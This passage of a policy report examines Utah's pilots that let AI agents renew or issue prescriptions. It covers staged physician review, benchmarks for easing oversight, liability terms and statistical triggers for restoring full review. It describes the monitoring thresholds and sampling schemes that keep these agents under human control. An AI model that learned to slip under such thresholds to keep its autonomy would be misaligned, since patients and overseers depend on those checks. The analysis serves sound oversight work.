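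It is less clear whether the state has extended the agreement. The first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the state may grant up to two extensions of 12 months each. In late October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still said it would have to decide on any continuation, and it announced no decision. Nonalgorithmic wrote about the service in the present tense in mid-November, so the service was probably still running, but that is weak evidence that the state formally extended the agreement.

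Phases two and three have therefore produced no public results for Doctronic. The pilot has so far provided useful evidence of how an agent performs when a doctor approves everything, but not of what happens to patients when the doctor stops approving every action.

### The newer pilots

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October 2026. August AI renews existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does. The software from Nolla Health and Expect Fitness also assesses the patient's condition and proposes a new treatment.

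| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review at first | Planned later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs at the same dose | Physician approves every renewal | Soon after sending, then random samples |
| Legion Health | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Physician reviews the first 250 requests before sending | Next 1,000 afterwards, then monthly samples |
| August AI | Renew non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults | Licensed prescriber reviews refills before patients get them | After sending |
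| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribe eight creams and gels | Physician review before sending, for the first 100 patients | Weekly for the next 400, then at least 10% a month |
| Expect Fitness | Assign diagnosis codes and draft pelvic floor exercise plans | Physical therapists review the plans | Less oversight only with regulators' written approval |

Nolla's app scores the patient's acne from a scan of her face, considers the score alongside her medical history and picks a treatment. The patient numbers in the table come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Some of the requirements in the state's FAQ are stricter. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and there must be at least 95% agreement with no missed exclusion "across hundreds of cases" before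 the next stage begins.

Nolla's 95% benchmark is looser than Legion's, even though Nolla's agent makes a new diagnosis. Five disagreements in 100 patients would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 11%. The state can defend the looser benchmark because a wrong acne cream usually causes redness or peeling and the patient can stop using it, while a missed sign of mania is far more serious. The software must also turn away patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding and those with severe acne. However, a wrong diagnosis carries a separate risk, since a rash that only looks like acne may go without proper treatment.

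The state has also responded to the board's complaint that nobody consulted it. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office. Nolla met with the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's prescription reviews. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals. Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

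### Access to care and the pace of expansion

State officials argue that patients need more care than clinicians can provide. The Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care. At the October announcement, Intermountain's chief strategy officer said that up to 40% of today's providers would retire by 2035. A comparison that counts only the agent's errors omits any harm to patients who run out of an antidepressant because they can't get an appointment. But after three months the office had no robust evidence that the pilot improved access, and it had scheduled most measurements of access for later phases.

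Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a doctor, told Politico that the AI runs more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", Becker's Hospital Review reports. The published results don't support this, because they measure the AI's agreement with doctors and so can't show that it does better than them. Showing a difference in safety would require data on what happens to patients.

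John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, fears that letting AI handle prescriptions will lead to letting it handle diagnostic tests. His concern is reasonable, since Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he envisions AI handling many routine medical tasks, including ordering tests. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs Doctronic handles low risk but also warns of scope creep. Utah allowed new acne prescriptions nine months after announcing renewals, before there was any public sign that Doctronic had completed its first phase. The best protection against scope creep is that each pilot has its own agreement and evidence requirements.

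Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. He calls Utah's approach a flawed regulatory playbook in the subtitle of his article, *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026). The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

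Because doctors benefit from keeping renewals and the company benefits from taking them over, there is reason to leave the decision about each phase to people who earn nothing from the result.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The state says patients keep all their legal remedies. Companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and their terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, according to the state. These rules don't settle whom a court would hold responsible. Mello says the courts haven't worked this out, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

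Jaiswal and colleagues report that Doctronic's terms of service deny a physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. If those terms still apply, they are hard to reconcile with the state's ban on broad disclaimers. The paper also reports that the terms relieve the company of the usual duty to keep and provide a medical record. Without that record, an injured patient would struggle to show what the agent asked and what she answered. A clinic that copies the Utah model should keep one even if the law doesn't require it.

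Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the board that individual physicians couldn't opt out because patients decide whether to use the service. A doctor may therefore be waiting for a patient to come in for a check-up and a new prescription while she renews the old one online.

### When to lift a stop and when to restore it

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, holds that AI systems should earn autonomy through demonstrated reliability. Utah applies the same principle, since its pilots are supposed to leave full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". The two could still differ over what counts as reliability. Utah mostly measures how often the agent agrees with physicians. This data is easy to collect, but the missing blood tests show that agreement can be high even when the agent is wrong.

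A clinic that wants to let an agent renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval should first choose a group narrow enough for the reviews to be informative, such as adults on stable doses of one type of blood pressure drug. The agent needs access to the results a careful doctor would check, and must pause if they are missing or old. Clinicians who don't work for the supplier should decide each case before seeing the agent's recommendation. The clinic should count dangerous errors separately and allow none. If 1,250 reviews found no dangerous errors, the true rate would probably be below about 0.24%. The clinic should also find out how patients fared after their renewals.

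Reviewing a renewal after it is sent, like vetoing one, is safe only if the reviewer can still prevent harm. For many renewals this is possible, because the patient already takes the drug and has some tablets left, so a call the next day is often soon enough. Weekly review may be enough for acne cream but would be far too slow for a heart drug the patient no longer tolerates.

Physician review should resume without a meeting to approve it. In the pilots where agents diagnose and treat patients, companies must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and the state's rules then return the agent to full physician review. A clinic should add triggers for a new model version, changed prescribing advice and a slow rise in disagreements, which might never cause an event serious enough to report.

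A monthly sample can detect such a rise. Suppose clinicians check 100 of 1,000 renewals each month, and the clinic restores full review if they disagree with 4 or more. If the true disagreement rate is 1%, the clinic would restore full review by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 4%, the clinic has a 57% chance of detecting the rise in the first month and an 82% chance within two months. Over those two months, about 80 patients would receive a renewal that a physician would have questioned. If the clinic can't accept that number for a particular drug, it should check more renewals or keep the stop.
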